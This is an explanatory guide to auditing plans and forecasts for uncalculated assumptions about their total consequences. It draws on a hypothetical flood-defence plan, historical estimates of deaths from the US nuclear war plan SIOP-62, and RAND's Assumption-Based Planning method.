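# Auditing Plans and Forecasts for Uncalculated Assumptions About Their Total Consequences

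## What an audit of overall impact checks

An audit of overall impact focuses on what a plan, forecast or scenario claims about total consequences, such as how many people a war would kill, how many homes a river would flood, or how far a safety measure would reduce a danger. Plans and warnings often depend on such a claim even though nobody has calculated it, or the calculation left out large effects. The reviewer finds the claim, asks for the figure behind it, and then either tests the figure or establishes that there isn't one.

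Overall impact means the total consequences of a plan or event over a stated population, a stated period and a stated set of effects. The people, places, effects and period included make up the scope of the total, and changing the scope can greatly change the total. In 1958 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body under the US National Security Council, estimated what American nuclear retaliation would do to the Soviet Union, China and their allies. According to the historian William Burr (2023), the subcommittee expected 71 million people out of 952 million to die at once and a total of 196 million to be dead after 30 days. Quoting the first figure as "the death toll" without stating its period would leave out nearly two thirds of the deaths expected within 30 days.

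### Forecasts, plans and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what will happen. A plan is a decision about what to do. A scenario is a description of one way events could go, with no claim that they will. Businesses often confuse forecasts with plans, and both with goals, which are what somebody would like to happen. The OTexts textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals* opens with a warning about this confusion.

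Armstrong (1983) writes in *Strategic Planning And Forecasting Fundamentals* that planning concerns what a firm should do, while forecasting concerns what will happen if the firm tries it in a given environment. Every plan therefore contains a forecast, written down or not, since nobody would choose a strategy without expecting it to achieve something. Armstrong's example is the Edsel, the car that Ford launched in 1957. From published accounts, he found no formal forecasting behind the strategic decision to launch it, and Ford lost $350 million.

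This kind of review also applies to scenarios, even though their writers disclaim prediction. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, describes its scenarios as coherent sets of assumptions about things like prices and technological change, and as "neither predictions nor forecasts". Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, attached a similar disclaimer to five scenarios for the future of AI. But a scenario usually still ends with an impact of some size. If, in a scenario, a sea wall breaks and a city loses electricity for a month, the writer need not say how probable that is, but the water must be deep enough to reach the substations and the damage bad enough to take a month to repair. The steps from the first event to the claimed overall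 impact are the chain of effects, and a reviewer can check whether each one is large enough to cause the next.

### How likely, and how much

A review can spend all its effort on whether an event will happen and never get to what the event would do. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, kept the two apart by treating a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? The answers form a table in which each row is a triplet, and the risk *R* is the whole table:

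*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Here *sᵢ* is a scenario, *pᵢ* its probability and *xᵢ* the damage it would do. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because multiplying hides the difference between a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of 10 deaths both come to 10. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes quantitative risk analysis as computing both the probability and the consequences. An audit of overall impact checks the damage estimates, *xᵢ*.

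A probability belongs to one row, with one level of damage, but people easily take it from a mild version of an event and attach it to a terrible one. "A pandemic is likely" and "a pandemic that makes half the country ill is likely" are separate claims. British officials deal with this by fixing the severity first. For every risk on the national list, they ask the responsible department for a reasonable worst case, which is a severe but plausible version of the event. According to a description of the method in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), assessors would otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

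Officials then score the chosen version for likelihood and impact. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), likelihood runs in five bands from under 0.2% to over 25%, measured over two years for malicious acts and five for everything else. Impact runs from 1 to 5 and depends on the worst consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen and a nationwide power cut are both rated catastrophic, but officials put the pandemic's likelihood at 5–25% and rate the power cut's as low. For the 2026 edition, they also raised the impact score for a water supply failure to 5 after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than they had expected, which estimates of how often water systems fail would not have shown.

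### A flood plan that counts sandbags

Suppose a river town has 4,000 homes on low ground, and its council plans for a severe flood by having crews fill 60,000 sandbags and stack them along the bank. Each month the council publishes the number of bags filled. It promises in its leaflets that the town will be safe, but nobody has worked out how many homes would stay dry.

A reviewer can work out that number by asking a few questions. If a wall one metre high takes 120 bags per metre of length, 60,000 bags make 500 metres of wall. That is just enough to close off the smaller of the two low-lying districts, which has 1,500 homes, and it leaves the 2,500 homes in the other district unprotected. Behind the wall, rainwater backs up through the drains and floods 300 of the 1,500 homes. So even if the crews fill every bag on time, only 1,200 homes stay dry and 2,800, or 70%, flood.

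The total also depends on the area it covers. The wall pushes water downstream onto a village, where it floods 150 homes that would otherwise have stayed dry. The plan therefore keeps 1,200 homes dry in the town, but a net 1,050 across the whole valley. Both figures are correct, and the council has to decide which one it means before it can compare sandbags with an alternative such as pumps.

This assumes that the water stays below the top of the wall. If it rises ten centimetres above the top, it pours over and the wall protects almost no homes. The height of the river is a load-bearing assumption, meaning one whose failure would force a significant change in the plan. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes techniques for finding such assumptions after planners have forgotten making them. The calculation does not include the yearly chance of the flood. Whether that chance is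 one in fifty or one in five hundred, the wall would still protect 1,200 homes when the water came.

Real flood programmes have a milder version of the same problem. In 2021 the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee praised the Environment Agency for being about to meet its target of "better protecting" 300,000 homes in England. The committee added that the net figure was lower, because builders were putting new houses on flood plains and climate change was making existing houses more vulnerable. The National Audit Office's *Resilience to flooding* (2023) reported that under the next programme, worth £5.6 billion and running to 2027, the agency now expected to better protect 200,000 properties, around 40% fewer than the government had planned. That is about 3% of the 6.3 million properties in England that the UK government now counts as at risk. A better protected home can still flood,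 since a defence that stops most floods may fail in the worst ones.

### Four faults

An audit of overall impact looks for four faults. The simplest is that nobody calculated the total. For example, a department might describe a danger only as "small." Paté-Cornell points out that qualitative assessments generally produce such adjectives. The department's conclusion then rests on an unquantified assumption, a claim about size with no figure or calculation behind it.

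A total may leave out large effects. In 1969, analysts preparing for arms control talks estimated that a nuclear war would kill scores of millions of people on both the American and the Soviet side. They counted deaths from blast but not from radiation or mass fires, and Burr records that they acknowledged their figures were too low. An official who sees only the summary table will miss such an admission.

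A total can also be sound but never reach the people deciding. The town's engineer might have worked out the 1,200 dry homes in a memo that her manager never passed on. In a different case, which Armstrong cites, planners at six hospitals had forecasts of falling demand but ignored them and built too much. Better reporting would have helped the town, but the hospital planners already had the forecasts.

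The remaining fault is a proxy measure, which planners count instead of the consequence that matters, as the council counted sandbags. Ford's stated objective for the Edsel was 3.3% to 3.5% of the car market, and Armstrong warns that a marketing department may pursue market share for years after doing so has stopped helping the company. American nuclear planners usually measured destruction chiefly by blast. Proxies are hard to avoid because planners often can't measure the consequence in advance, just as the council couldn't count dry homes before the flood. They become a fault when nobody has worked out how the measure relates to the consequence planners want.

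One plan can have several of these faults, and the council's has at least two. Naming each fault is useful because the repairs differ. Someone has to calculate a missing total, but a total that a manager already has only needs to be passed on.

### Who carries out the audit, and what they can see

The planning body can see the most because it has its own data, its secret material and the people who made the assumptions, but those people are poorly placed to notice what they assumed. The UK government tries to correct for this in its risk assessment by putting departments' work before panels from industry, local bodies, charities and universities, which it describes as a way to avoid groupthink.

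A separate office can do the audit. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee did this for nuclear war from inside the US government, while the National Audit Office, which is independent of the British government, audits public spending for Parliament. Such an office can usually see official records, and its reputation depends less on the plan than the planners' does. It still relies heavily on what the planners wrote down.

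Legislatures have less secret information to work from but more power to demand an explanation. In March 1974 the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet strike limited to military targets might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties. Senator Clifford Case asked for the basis of the figure. *Limited Nuclear War*, a Scientific American article by the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel, describes what followed. Schlesinger returned in September with computer calculations showing about 800,000 deaths, assuming that one warhead hit each of 1,054 missile silos and that people had and used extensive civil defence. Some senators still doubted the figure, and Congress's research office, the Office of Technology Assessment, convened an expert panel that included Drell. The panel reported in February 1975 that the figure was substantially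 too low because the department had paid too little attention to intermediate and long-term effects. It also said the assumed attack did not look like a serious attempt to destroy the missiles. The department's analysts then reran their calculations.

The panel also said a proper total should include deaths from fires and from the loss of medical care, cancers, infections in people whose resistance had been weakened by radiation, harm to rescuers entering the area, and effects in Canada. An appendix to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* reproduces the list. Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war* reported that the office carried out the wider study and concluded that the indirect and long-term effects were at least as significant as the immediate deaths. The office also concluded that these effects could not be calculated, so it could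 not give the legislature a full total.

Outsiders have the least information to work with. Groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility have published their own estimates of deaths in a nuclear war. The physics they need is public, because the US government published a standard handbook on weapon effects in 1957. But the targets and the planned number of warheads are mostly secret, and the Defense Department has refused to release some casualty estimates from as far back as the 1960s. An outsider can therefore calculate what a given attack would do but has to guess at the attack. Readers of the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) face a smaller gap of the same kind, because it is the external version of an internal assessment and officials leave out some highly sensitive areas.

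### The order of the work

The steps below go from the cheapest to the most laborious, more or less, and each one supplies something that a later one needs.

1. Ask for the total. The planners may already have it, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff did when the Kennedy White House asked in 1961 how many people their war plan would kill. If they don't, that is already a finding.
2. Find the assumptions. These include the ones nobody wrote down, such as the height of the river.
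3. Rebuild the calculation, following the chain of effects from the action to the overall impact. A chain with a missing step shows up here, because the arithmetic cannot get past it.
4. Vary the inputs. A reviewer changes one assumption at a time and recalculates, to see which of them the total really hangs on.
5. Look for omissions. This needs a separate search, since an effect that the planners left out of the calculation has no input to vary. No amount of adjusting the wall's height would have revealed the village downstream.
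6. Report the result as a number, a range or a stated gap, with its scope attached, and send it to the people who will decide as well as to the planners.

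## Asking planners for the total: the American nuclear war plan of 1960–61

In the spring of 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst on loan to the Pentagon, drafted a question for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services: how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the Chiefs' plans for general nuclear war were "carried out as planned"? Bob Komer, a White House national security aide, sent it in President Kennedy's name.

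The American plan, SIOP-62, was the first Single Integrated Operational Plan. It combined the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army in one attack, and took effect on 1 April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reports that the full force would have sent 3,240 weapons against 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The smaller alert force, the bombers and missiles that could leave at short notice, would have sent 1,706 weapons against 725 aiming points.

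### Ellsberg's question and the two answers

Ellsberg thought he was asking for a figure that didn't exist. Colonels he knew on the Air Staff had told him they had never seen a total for the deaths the plan would cause. They had exact counts of the targets and of the planes needed, he recalled in *The Doomsday Machine*, a 2017 Democracy Now! interview, "but not victims".

*American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (Ellsberg, 2009) explains that Ellsberg also wanted the question to give the secretary of defense bargaining power to change the Chiefs' plans. If the Joint Staff had no estimate, it would have to admit that to the president. If it improvised one, he expected the figure to be absurdly low and easy to expose. He asked about only part of the world so that the staff could not stall by saying it still had to work out the deaths in Albania.

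The Chiefs answered about a week later, and Ellsberg said in the interview that he had been wrong. They sent a one-page graph of deaths in millions against time in months. The line began at 275 million, the number expected to die within hours, and rose in a straight line to 325 million at six months, an arbitrary cutoff.

In his second question, Ellsberg asked for deaths from American weapons in every country, and the answer took about another week. It added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries near the Soviet bloc and China, such as Finland, Austria and Afghanistan. Fallout might kill another 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind. Ellsberg gives the total as roughly 600 million, when the world had 3 billion people. The parts add up to 625 million, or 525 million if the wind spared Western Europe, so even this total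 depends on an assumption about the wind. It also leaves out the injured and anyone killed by Soviet retaliation, because he didn't ask about them in either question.

The Chiefs replied quickly, but that doesn't prove they had these totals on file, since a week may be long enough to assemble one from data on targets. Still, the colonels knew only that they hadn't seen a total, and a reviewer who took their word and reported that nobody could give one would have been wrong.

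The Chiefs also showed no embarrassment. Ellsberg had prepared for a missing total or a low one. Instead, he promptly received an enormous total from people who were willing to carry out the plan anyway, and it gave him none of the leverage he had hoped for.

### Checking the account against other records

Nobody has found the graph or the table. Burr calls the documentary record elusive but notes that the National Archives still holds unprocessed Pentagon records from those years, so the papers may turn up. For now the figures depend on Ellsberg's memory, and the best available test is to compare them with surviving documents.

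The closest document is a Joint Chiefs report on the Berlin crisis from June 1961, a few weeks after Ellsberg's question. Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified records, published the report's estimates for SIOP-62. The report estimated that an attack by the full force would kill 108 million of the 217 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million of the 650 million in China, a total of 212 million. It would also kill 2.6 million Poles. At least one of the Soviet figures is wrong, because the report gives the deaths as 54% of the population, but 108 million is only 50% of 217 million.

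Ellsberg's total is higher than 212 million mostly because his second answer counted some 300 million people outside the Soviet Union and China.

The period each estimate covers explains another part of the difference. In September 1961 Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, criticised SIOP-62 in a memorandum to General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative. In the memorandum, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) gives the same 54% for Soviet deaths, so he was probably using the same calculation, but he says the figure covers only the first 72 hours. On Ellsberg's graph, about 49 million of the 325 million deaths occur after that.

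The graph implies about 276 million dead in the Soviet Union and China after 72 hours. The June report gives 212 million for the same countries and period, and apparently for the same plan. The difference of about 64 million remains unexplained.

Ellsberg may have misremembered, and the surviving papers don't settle the question, but some evidence supports him. In 1983 the writer Fred Kaplan, who had taken notes from Navy files that were briefly open to researchers, published an estimate that the full force would kill 285 million Russians and Chinese and injure 40 million more. His estimate of deaths is much closer to Ellsberg's 275 million than to the Chiefs' 212 million. Kaplan's dead and injured also add up to 325 million, exactly Ellsberg's figure for six months. This could be a coincidence, or the graph's makers may have assumed that all the injured would die. If Kaplan's notes are right,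 at least two estimates for the same attack were circulating, perhaps because analysts made different assumptions about how many weapons would arrive or how well people could shelter from fallout.

Poland was the most populous Soviet satellite, so a war that killed 100 million people in Eastern Europe could hardly have killed only 2.6 million there, unless almost all the deaths came from fallout after the third day. The shape of Ellsberg's graph is also odd, because only 15% of the deaths on it came after the initial blow, whereas most did in the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's 1958 estimate.

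So other sources give good support for a total of 200 to 300 million early deaths in the Soviet Union and China, but Ellsberg is the only source for the figure of 600 million.

### The totals that already existed

The Net Evaluation Subcommittee had been estimating deaths on both sides for years. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014) describes its work. In the 1958 report, the imagined Soviet attack that started the war killed 50 million of 179 million Americans and left 9 million sick or injured. In the 1959 report, a different imagined war killed 60 million Americans within a year and 96 million Russians. Radiation caused more than half the deaths on each side.

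Kennedy heard his first briefing from the subcommittee on 20 July 1961. The briefing described a Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963 that would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans outright. A month after the American retaliation, 67 million people would be dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China.

The study that led to SIOP-62 even included a casualty estimate, so the planners had one about a year and a half before Ellsberg asked for it. In 1958 Eisenhower had asked the subcommittee's staff which targets would best deter a Soviet attack. They reported in October 1959 that the United States should aim at an "optimum mix" of military sites and cities, and that a successful attack would cause casualties of more than 35% in the Soviet Union and 15% in China. With the population figures the Chiefs used in 1961, that comes to more than 170 million people.

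The colonels probably didn't know because very few people were allowed to. The 1959 study was so secret that regular members of the subcommittee, including the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had no part in it. Kennedy told those at the July 1961 briefing to keep the meeting and its purpose secret. The Center for Public Integrity notes that the government long concealed the panel's existence. An honest mid-level officer in such an organisation will say that there is no total, and a reviewer who asks only at that level will believe him.

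These estimates cannot simply be ranked from low to high, because each has its own scope:

| Estimate | Where | Period | Attack | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee, 1958 (National Security Archive) | Whole Sino-Soviet bloc | 30 days | Retaliation in 1961 | 196 million |
| Subcommittee, July 1961 (National Security Archive) | Soviet Union and China | One month | Retaliation in 1963 | 143 million |
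| Joint Chiefs, June 1961 (Unredacted) | Soviet Union and China | Probably 72 hours | SIOP-62, full force | 212 million |
| Kaplan's figure (Burr) | Soviet Union and China | Not stated | SIOP-62, full force | 285 million |
| First answer (Ellsberg) | Soviet Union and China | Six months | War plan "as planned" | 325 million |
| Second answer (Ellsberg) | All countries hit by American weapons or fallout | Probably six months | War plan "as planned" | About 600 million |

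### Kistiakowsky's review of SIOP-62

A few months before Ellsberg's question, Eisenhower had sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to find out how the planners worked. Kistiakowsky and two colleagues attended briefings by the planning staff in Nebraska from 3 to 5 November 1960. General Thomas Power directed the staff and also commanded the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range nuclear force. According to Burr, Power cooperated only because Kistiakowsky carried a letter from the president giving him nearly the authority of the secretary of defense.

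Much of the review dealt with the damage criteria, which set how badly a target had to be damaged and how certain the planners had to be of causing that damage. For Soviet nuclear forces, they apparently required a 90% probability of severe damage. For cities, they required a 90% probability of destroying half the industrial floor space. Because bombers crash and missiles fail, planners assigned several weapons to one target to reach these probabilities.

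In February 1961, the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, asked how many weapons the criteria would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three 80-kiloton weapons, which together had about eleven times the explosive power of the 22-kiloton bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The size of the attack depended on the required probability, which looked like a technical detail. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, told McNamara that lowering it from 90% to 70% would halve the forces needed, and raising it to 99% would double them.

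Kistiakowsky questioned whether the criteria led to "overkill", meaning destruction far beyond what the objective required. He also objected that they counted only blast, not fire or radiation. This omission led planners to underestimate the deaths and overestimate the number of weapons they needed. The overestimate suited a command that wanted a larger force. Roy Johnson, Power's deputy on the planning staff, later said that overkill had built up the Strategic Air Command's prestige and created a need for a larger budget, though he was an admiral in the Navy, the Air Force's rival.

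The same concern appears in the text of the review, parts of which are still secret. In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, Kistiakowsky warned that flawed methods might matter little while the planners had so many weapons to assign. Once they planned for the smaller force that might survive a surprise attack, the same methods could produce "evidence" that the United States had too few. The briefings featured computers heavily, but he found that so many steps depended on judgment that the machine calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". For two important parts of the plan, the staff had worked out an answer by machine and then redone the work by judgment. A Navy inquiry that autumn concluded that computers did less than 5% of the targeting work.

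Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, also found that the planners scored a weapon that missed its target as zero damage, even though, as he put it, "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". In *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, he asked the Chiefs to revise the criteria so that targets would be destroyed "once instead of several times".

Even so, Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the plan was the best anyone could expect in the circumstances, and advised him to put it into effect and have the criteria reviewed for later plans. Eisenhower, who had about two months left in office, told an aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him, but he did not stop it.

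The next plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962. According to the official account, the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), Power told the Chiefs repeatedly in 1961 that the existing guidance would be adequate for the new plan. In June he also reported improvements in method, but the Atlantic and Pacific commands' representatives on his staff said that the methods were practically unchanged and that the new plan would have the same defects as the old one.

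The Chiefs issued new guidance in October. It set out five attack options, some of which avoided cities, and allowed the president to spare China or the satellite countries. These changes answered some of McNamara's complaints, but planners still built the attacks to the kind of criteria that Kistiakowsky had questioned. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, shows that the guidance still demanded a 90% expectancy of severe damage to nuclear sites. It also called for significant damage to 70% of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities, and planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

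### Wording the request

The Chiefs answered Ellsberg's question because it was short and came from the president. The question also left them to decide several things that a reviewer would want to specify in advance.

The most obvious question is whose deaths to count. Asking first about two countries was good tactics, but the resulting figure covered only about half the deaths in the second answer. People who repeat a narrow figure can easily mistake it for the total. This happened in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which first printed the Chiefs' 1961 estimate as 275 million in Burr's 2023 article and later corrected it to 600 million. Asking for each country's deaths on a separate line, followed by the sum, makes this mistake harder to make and keeps allies and neutrals from being left out, as the people of Finland were in the first answer.

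The request should name at least two dates by which to count deaths. Kaysen's reader knew that 54% meant deaths within three days only because Kaysen said so in brackets. When many of the deaths come from radiation, an early cutoff leaves them out of the total even if nobody denies that they would happen.

The request should also ask about each effect separately. Ellsberg asked how many people would be killed, and the Chiefs could answer without saying that they had ignored fire. When the Office of Technology Assessment compared studies of nuclear attacks in the 1970s, it asked separately about disabling injuries, fallout and the possible extent of fire damage, so that a missing estimate would show up as a blank. No reviewer will think of every effect, so the request should ask the planners to list what they left out. It should say "deaths" or "injuries" rather than "casualties", which usually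 means both. Kaysen used "casualties" for figures he had just described as people killed.

The phrase "as planned" also leaves important conditions unstated. SIOP-62 would kill about 80 million people in the Soviet Union if only the alert force flew and 108 million if the full force did. In the subcommittee's 1957 report, American deaths fell from 85 million to 46 million when air defences were on high alert before the Soviet attack. A planner who is free to choose the conditions can pick the ones that give the smaller number. Whoever asks for the total therefore has to specify which forces take part, how much warning they have and who is at war. At a briefing on SIOP-62, General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked whether the attack could leave out China if China wasn't fighting. Power reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really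 screw up the plan".

Conditions matter just as much when someone proposes an alternative. An annex to Kaysen's memorandum sketched a surprise raid by 41 bombers on Soviet bomber bases and missile sites, which would probably kill not much more than 500,000 people. That is far fewer than 108 million, but the figure covers only the first raid and assumes no gross errors in the bombing. It leaves out the follow-on attacks, and the deaths in America and Europe if the Soviets used any surviving weapons. The larger figure also leaves out retaliation, but a reviewer would still want both plans carried through to the end of the war before comparing them.

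Finally, the request has to reach someone who has the answer and cannot refuse to give it. Ellsberg first planned to send his question in the name of the secretary of defense, but the White House took it over. The people responsible for a plan should not, however, be the only ones to calculate its consequences. In August 1961 the Navy sent Power's staff the results of its own war game of SIOP-62. Power objected that civilian organisations had taken part and seen secret information. He stopped his staff's manual war games, had the information from them destroyed, and asked the Chiefs to have other commands stop games involving his forces. The Navy denied any breach of secrecy. The Chiefs later barred civilian contractors from games of current plans but let commanders test the parts that directly concerned them.

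An independent office may not last either. McNamara had the Net Evaluation Subcommittee abolished by early 1965, arguing that other Pentagon offices did its work better. James Goodby, a former staff member, suspected that McNamara resented a body that gave the military its own channel to the White House. It is safer to ask for the calculation along with the total, so that someone else can repeat it later.

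A fuller version of Ellsberg's question might have read like this:

> Suppose the full force attacks under SIOP-62 after 28 hours' preparation. Separately, suppose only the alert force attacks. In each case, how many people will die in each country, including the United States and its allies, within three days, six months and five years? Count deaths from blast, fire, fallout, hunger and lack of medical care, and from the Soviet response. Give injuries separately. Where you have no estimate, write "not estimated". List any other effects you left out. Say who made the calculation and when, and attach it.

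The Joint Staff could not have answered all of this in a week, so it was better to send Ellsberg's short question first and this one as soon as the graph came back.

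## Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

The Joint Chiefs sent Ellsberg a total as a line on a graph, and the phrase "as planned" stood in for almost all their assumptions about the attack. Before a reviewer can rebuild a total like that, or calculate a missing one, someone has to list the assumptions it depends on.

One way to draw up the list is Assumption-Based Planning, which James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army. They had been helping with Army 21, an exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. Army planners had been extending current trends into a likely future, and RAND thought this a poor guide once the Soviet empire had collapsed. RAND's 1993 report on the method starts from a plan that already exists and has five steps:

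1. Identify the important assumptions.
2. Find the ones that events could overturn.
3. Define signposts, which warn that an assumption is starting to fail.
4. Define shaping actions, which usually help an assumption to hold.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

### What counts as an assumption

In the 1993 report, an assumption is any assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations, whether or not it is doubtful. One of the examples is "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks". The precise number makes this sound like a fact, but RAND treats it as an assumption because analysts can only estimate such a number by indirect measurement.

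Planners state some assumptions because a superior told them to ("assume there will still be a NATO") or because they chose to. They leave others unstated because they haven't noticed them or because nobody wants to discuss them. The Army's draft doctrine of 1990 rested on the unstated assumption that the United States would still have a separate Army in 15 years. Few officers would want to raise that question in a meeting, but an outside reviewer can.

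An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly were the assumption false. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations. By this test the assumption is unimportant, because the Army would operate in much the same way if it fought alone, even though it had spent a great deal preparing to fight with allies. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would work. This assumption is important, because the doctrine would have serious problems if they didn't. Dewar later renamed such assumptions "load-bearing", probably because "important" invites people to list whatever they care about most.

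RAND's team read the doctrine documents, interviewed their writers, and agreed with the writers on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 stated and eight unstated. The 1993 report prints nine of the 23 as a sample, and the team concluded that only the unstated ones among the nine were arguably important. This is one case, judged by the people who did the search, but it suggests that a reviewer who only copies a plan's own list of assumptions may miss the important ones.

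The RAND team mainly wanted assumptions about the world outside the Army's control, a restriction that makes the method awkward for auditing overall impact. Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, note the same restriction in Dewar's later book, which leaves out assumptions about how planners hope the plan will perform. An audit must include those assumptions, such as "The wall will keep 1,200 homes dry." A reviewer should therefore apply the test to the total as well as to the plan, asking how many homes would stay dry if an assumption were false.

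### Searching the text

The easiest assumptions to find have the form "the world will be like this, therefore we will do that". More often, planners describe the future in general terms and then say what they will do, and the reviewer has to work out the connection. RAND recommends taking each statement of what the organisation will do and asking what it implies about the world. Statements that reflect a choice are the most useful. "We will stress offensive operations" implies some reason why attacking should work better than defending, whereas "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" implies very little, because no army would choose to produce poor ones.

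Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), an anonymous online summary of Dewar's book, suggests finding assumptions by marking every "will" and "must" in the plan. "Will" tends to mark a belief about the world ("competition will be brutal"), while "must" marks a belief about what the organisation has to do or is able to do ("the logistics system must handle increased volume"). The summary goes too far in calling every "will" a load-bearing assumption, because many are trivial. The reviewer still has to suppose each one false to see whether the plan depends on it.

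A word search also can't find unwritten assumptions. To find those, Lessonist suggests looking for a missing "therefore", meaning an expensive action with no stated reason. If a company plans a large new factory but doesn't forecast higher demand, its managers may be assuming that spare capacity will frighten off competitors. By contrast, the council in the flood example gave a reason for the sandbags but no calculation.

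The 1993 report recommends that reviewers look beyond documents and consult speeches, testimony, earlier studies and the people who wrote the plan. Dewar's 2002 RAND book suggests showing outsiders the list of load-bearing assumptions and telling them that these are all the planners could think of. Newcomers often add something that seemed too obvious to mention, and some of the most critical assumptions emerge this way.

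Planners can also create assumptions while solving a problem. In Dewar's example, a company responds to a rival's cheaper production by rebuilding its own factories in a novel way. The investment stretches its finances, so the company now depends on interest rates staying stable for three years, a condition unrelated to the original threat. Similarly, the wall in the river town trapped rainwater behind it, so the plan came to depend on the drains, which someone studying only the river would not have thought about.

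### Which assumptions could fail

An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. The period matters because almost any assumption can fail over a long enough time. RAND asks planners to look for what *could* happen and not to narrow the possibilities to a best guess. For example, the US Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy had overrun Europe, the Europeans had asked the Americans to leave, or voters at home had demanded withdrawal. Instead, the Soviet threat disappeared, which the RAND team admits it would not have picked as the most plausible way for the assumption to fail.

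To get experts away from current trends, the team asked them to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that no major nuclear war had taken place. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. The group then saw everyone's questions, wrote new ones, ranked them, and explained how they related to the Army's way of operating. Sixteen people started and 14 finished, all of them at RAND, although almost half were serving officers. One question was whether the United Nations could now enforce sanctions militarily. If it could, that would undermine the assumption that the Army would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability.

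The exercise is easy to adapt to a total. Suppose the flood is over and the reviewer can ask ten yes-or-no questions to estimate how many homes stayed dry. The reviewer would ask early on whether the water went over the wall, and wouldn't spend a question on whether the council published its monthly figure for sandbags.

A thorough search may produce far too many assumptions. RAND sets no limit, though it says 2,000 is clearly too many, and it advises against shortening the list early. If the list has to be cut, planners should rank the assumptions by importance multiplied by probability of failure, and involve the organisation's leaders in deciding what to cut.

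RAND later produced a much stricter procedure for weapons programmes. *Identifying Acquisition Framing Assumptions Through Structured Deliberation* (Arena and Mayer, 2014) describes a workshop that ends with only three to five "framing assumptions". Each has to be specific to the programme, impossible to work around, and not a consequence of a broader assumption. On the F-35 fighter, for example, managers assumed that testing would be more efficient than on earlier aircraft. That followed from a broader assumption that the design was mature, so only the assumption about the design would go on the list.

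A short list of assumptions is easier for managers to watch, but it can mislead someone who is checking a total. Suppose four inputs are multiplied together and each is 20% too high. No single error would make anyone rethink the plan, but together they make the total more than double what it should be (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A reviewer should keep the longer list until they know how the assumptions combine, and use a sensitivity test to see which ones move the total.

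### Signposts, shaping and hedging

The remaining steps deal with load-bearing assumptions that could fail. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that an assumption is becoming more or less secure. RAND gives the example of Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold. European countries informally limited Soviet suppliers to 35% of their oil and gas markets, but if relations improved and the limit was lifted, cheap Soviet gas could lower prices. Shell's planners therefore listed people who might lead a Soviet reform movement, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. Shell got its warning in 1985, when Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

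Clear signposts are often hard to find. RAND's team tried to define one that would show the United Nations was taking over from the United States as the world's policeman, but decided that even seven UN interventions in a row would leave room for doubt.

A shaping action is usually meant to keep an assumption true, while a hedging action prepares the planner for its failure. In the 2002 book, someone with an unreliable car who is planning a dinner date can have the car repaired (shaping) or join an auto club that rescues stranded drivers (hedging). The river town could shape its main assumption by releasing water from a reservoir before the storm, so the river's peak stays below the top of the wall. It could hedge by arranging shelters for the 1,200 households the wall is supposed to protect.

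Iley and Bil wanted a method for managing support contracts that last for decades. They object that Assumption-Based Planning has no continuous review after planning ends and no explicit step for identifying why an assumption might fail. Their point about causes seems overstated, since RAND tells planners to record the different ways each assumption could fail. The objection about review is stronger, because someone has to watch the signposts. RAND expects planners to add to the list of assumptions in each planning cycle, but a plan may run for years between cycles.

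Someone auditing a total can often stop after the second step. RAND found stopping early useful, and designing signposts and hedges is mostly the planners' job.

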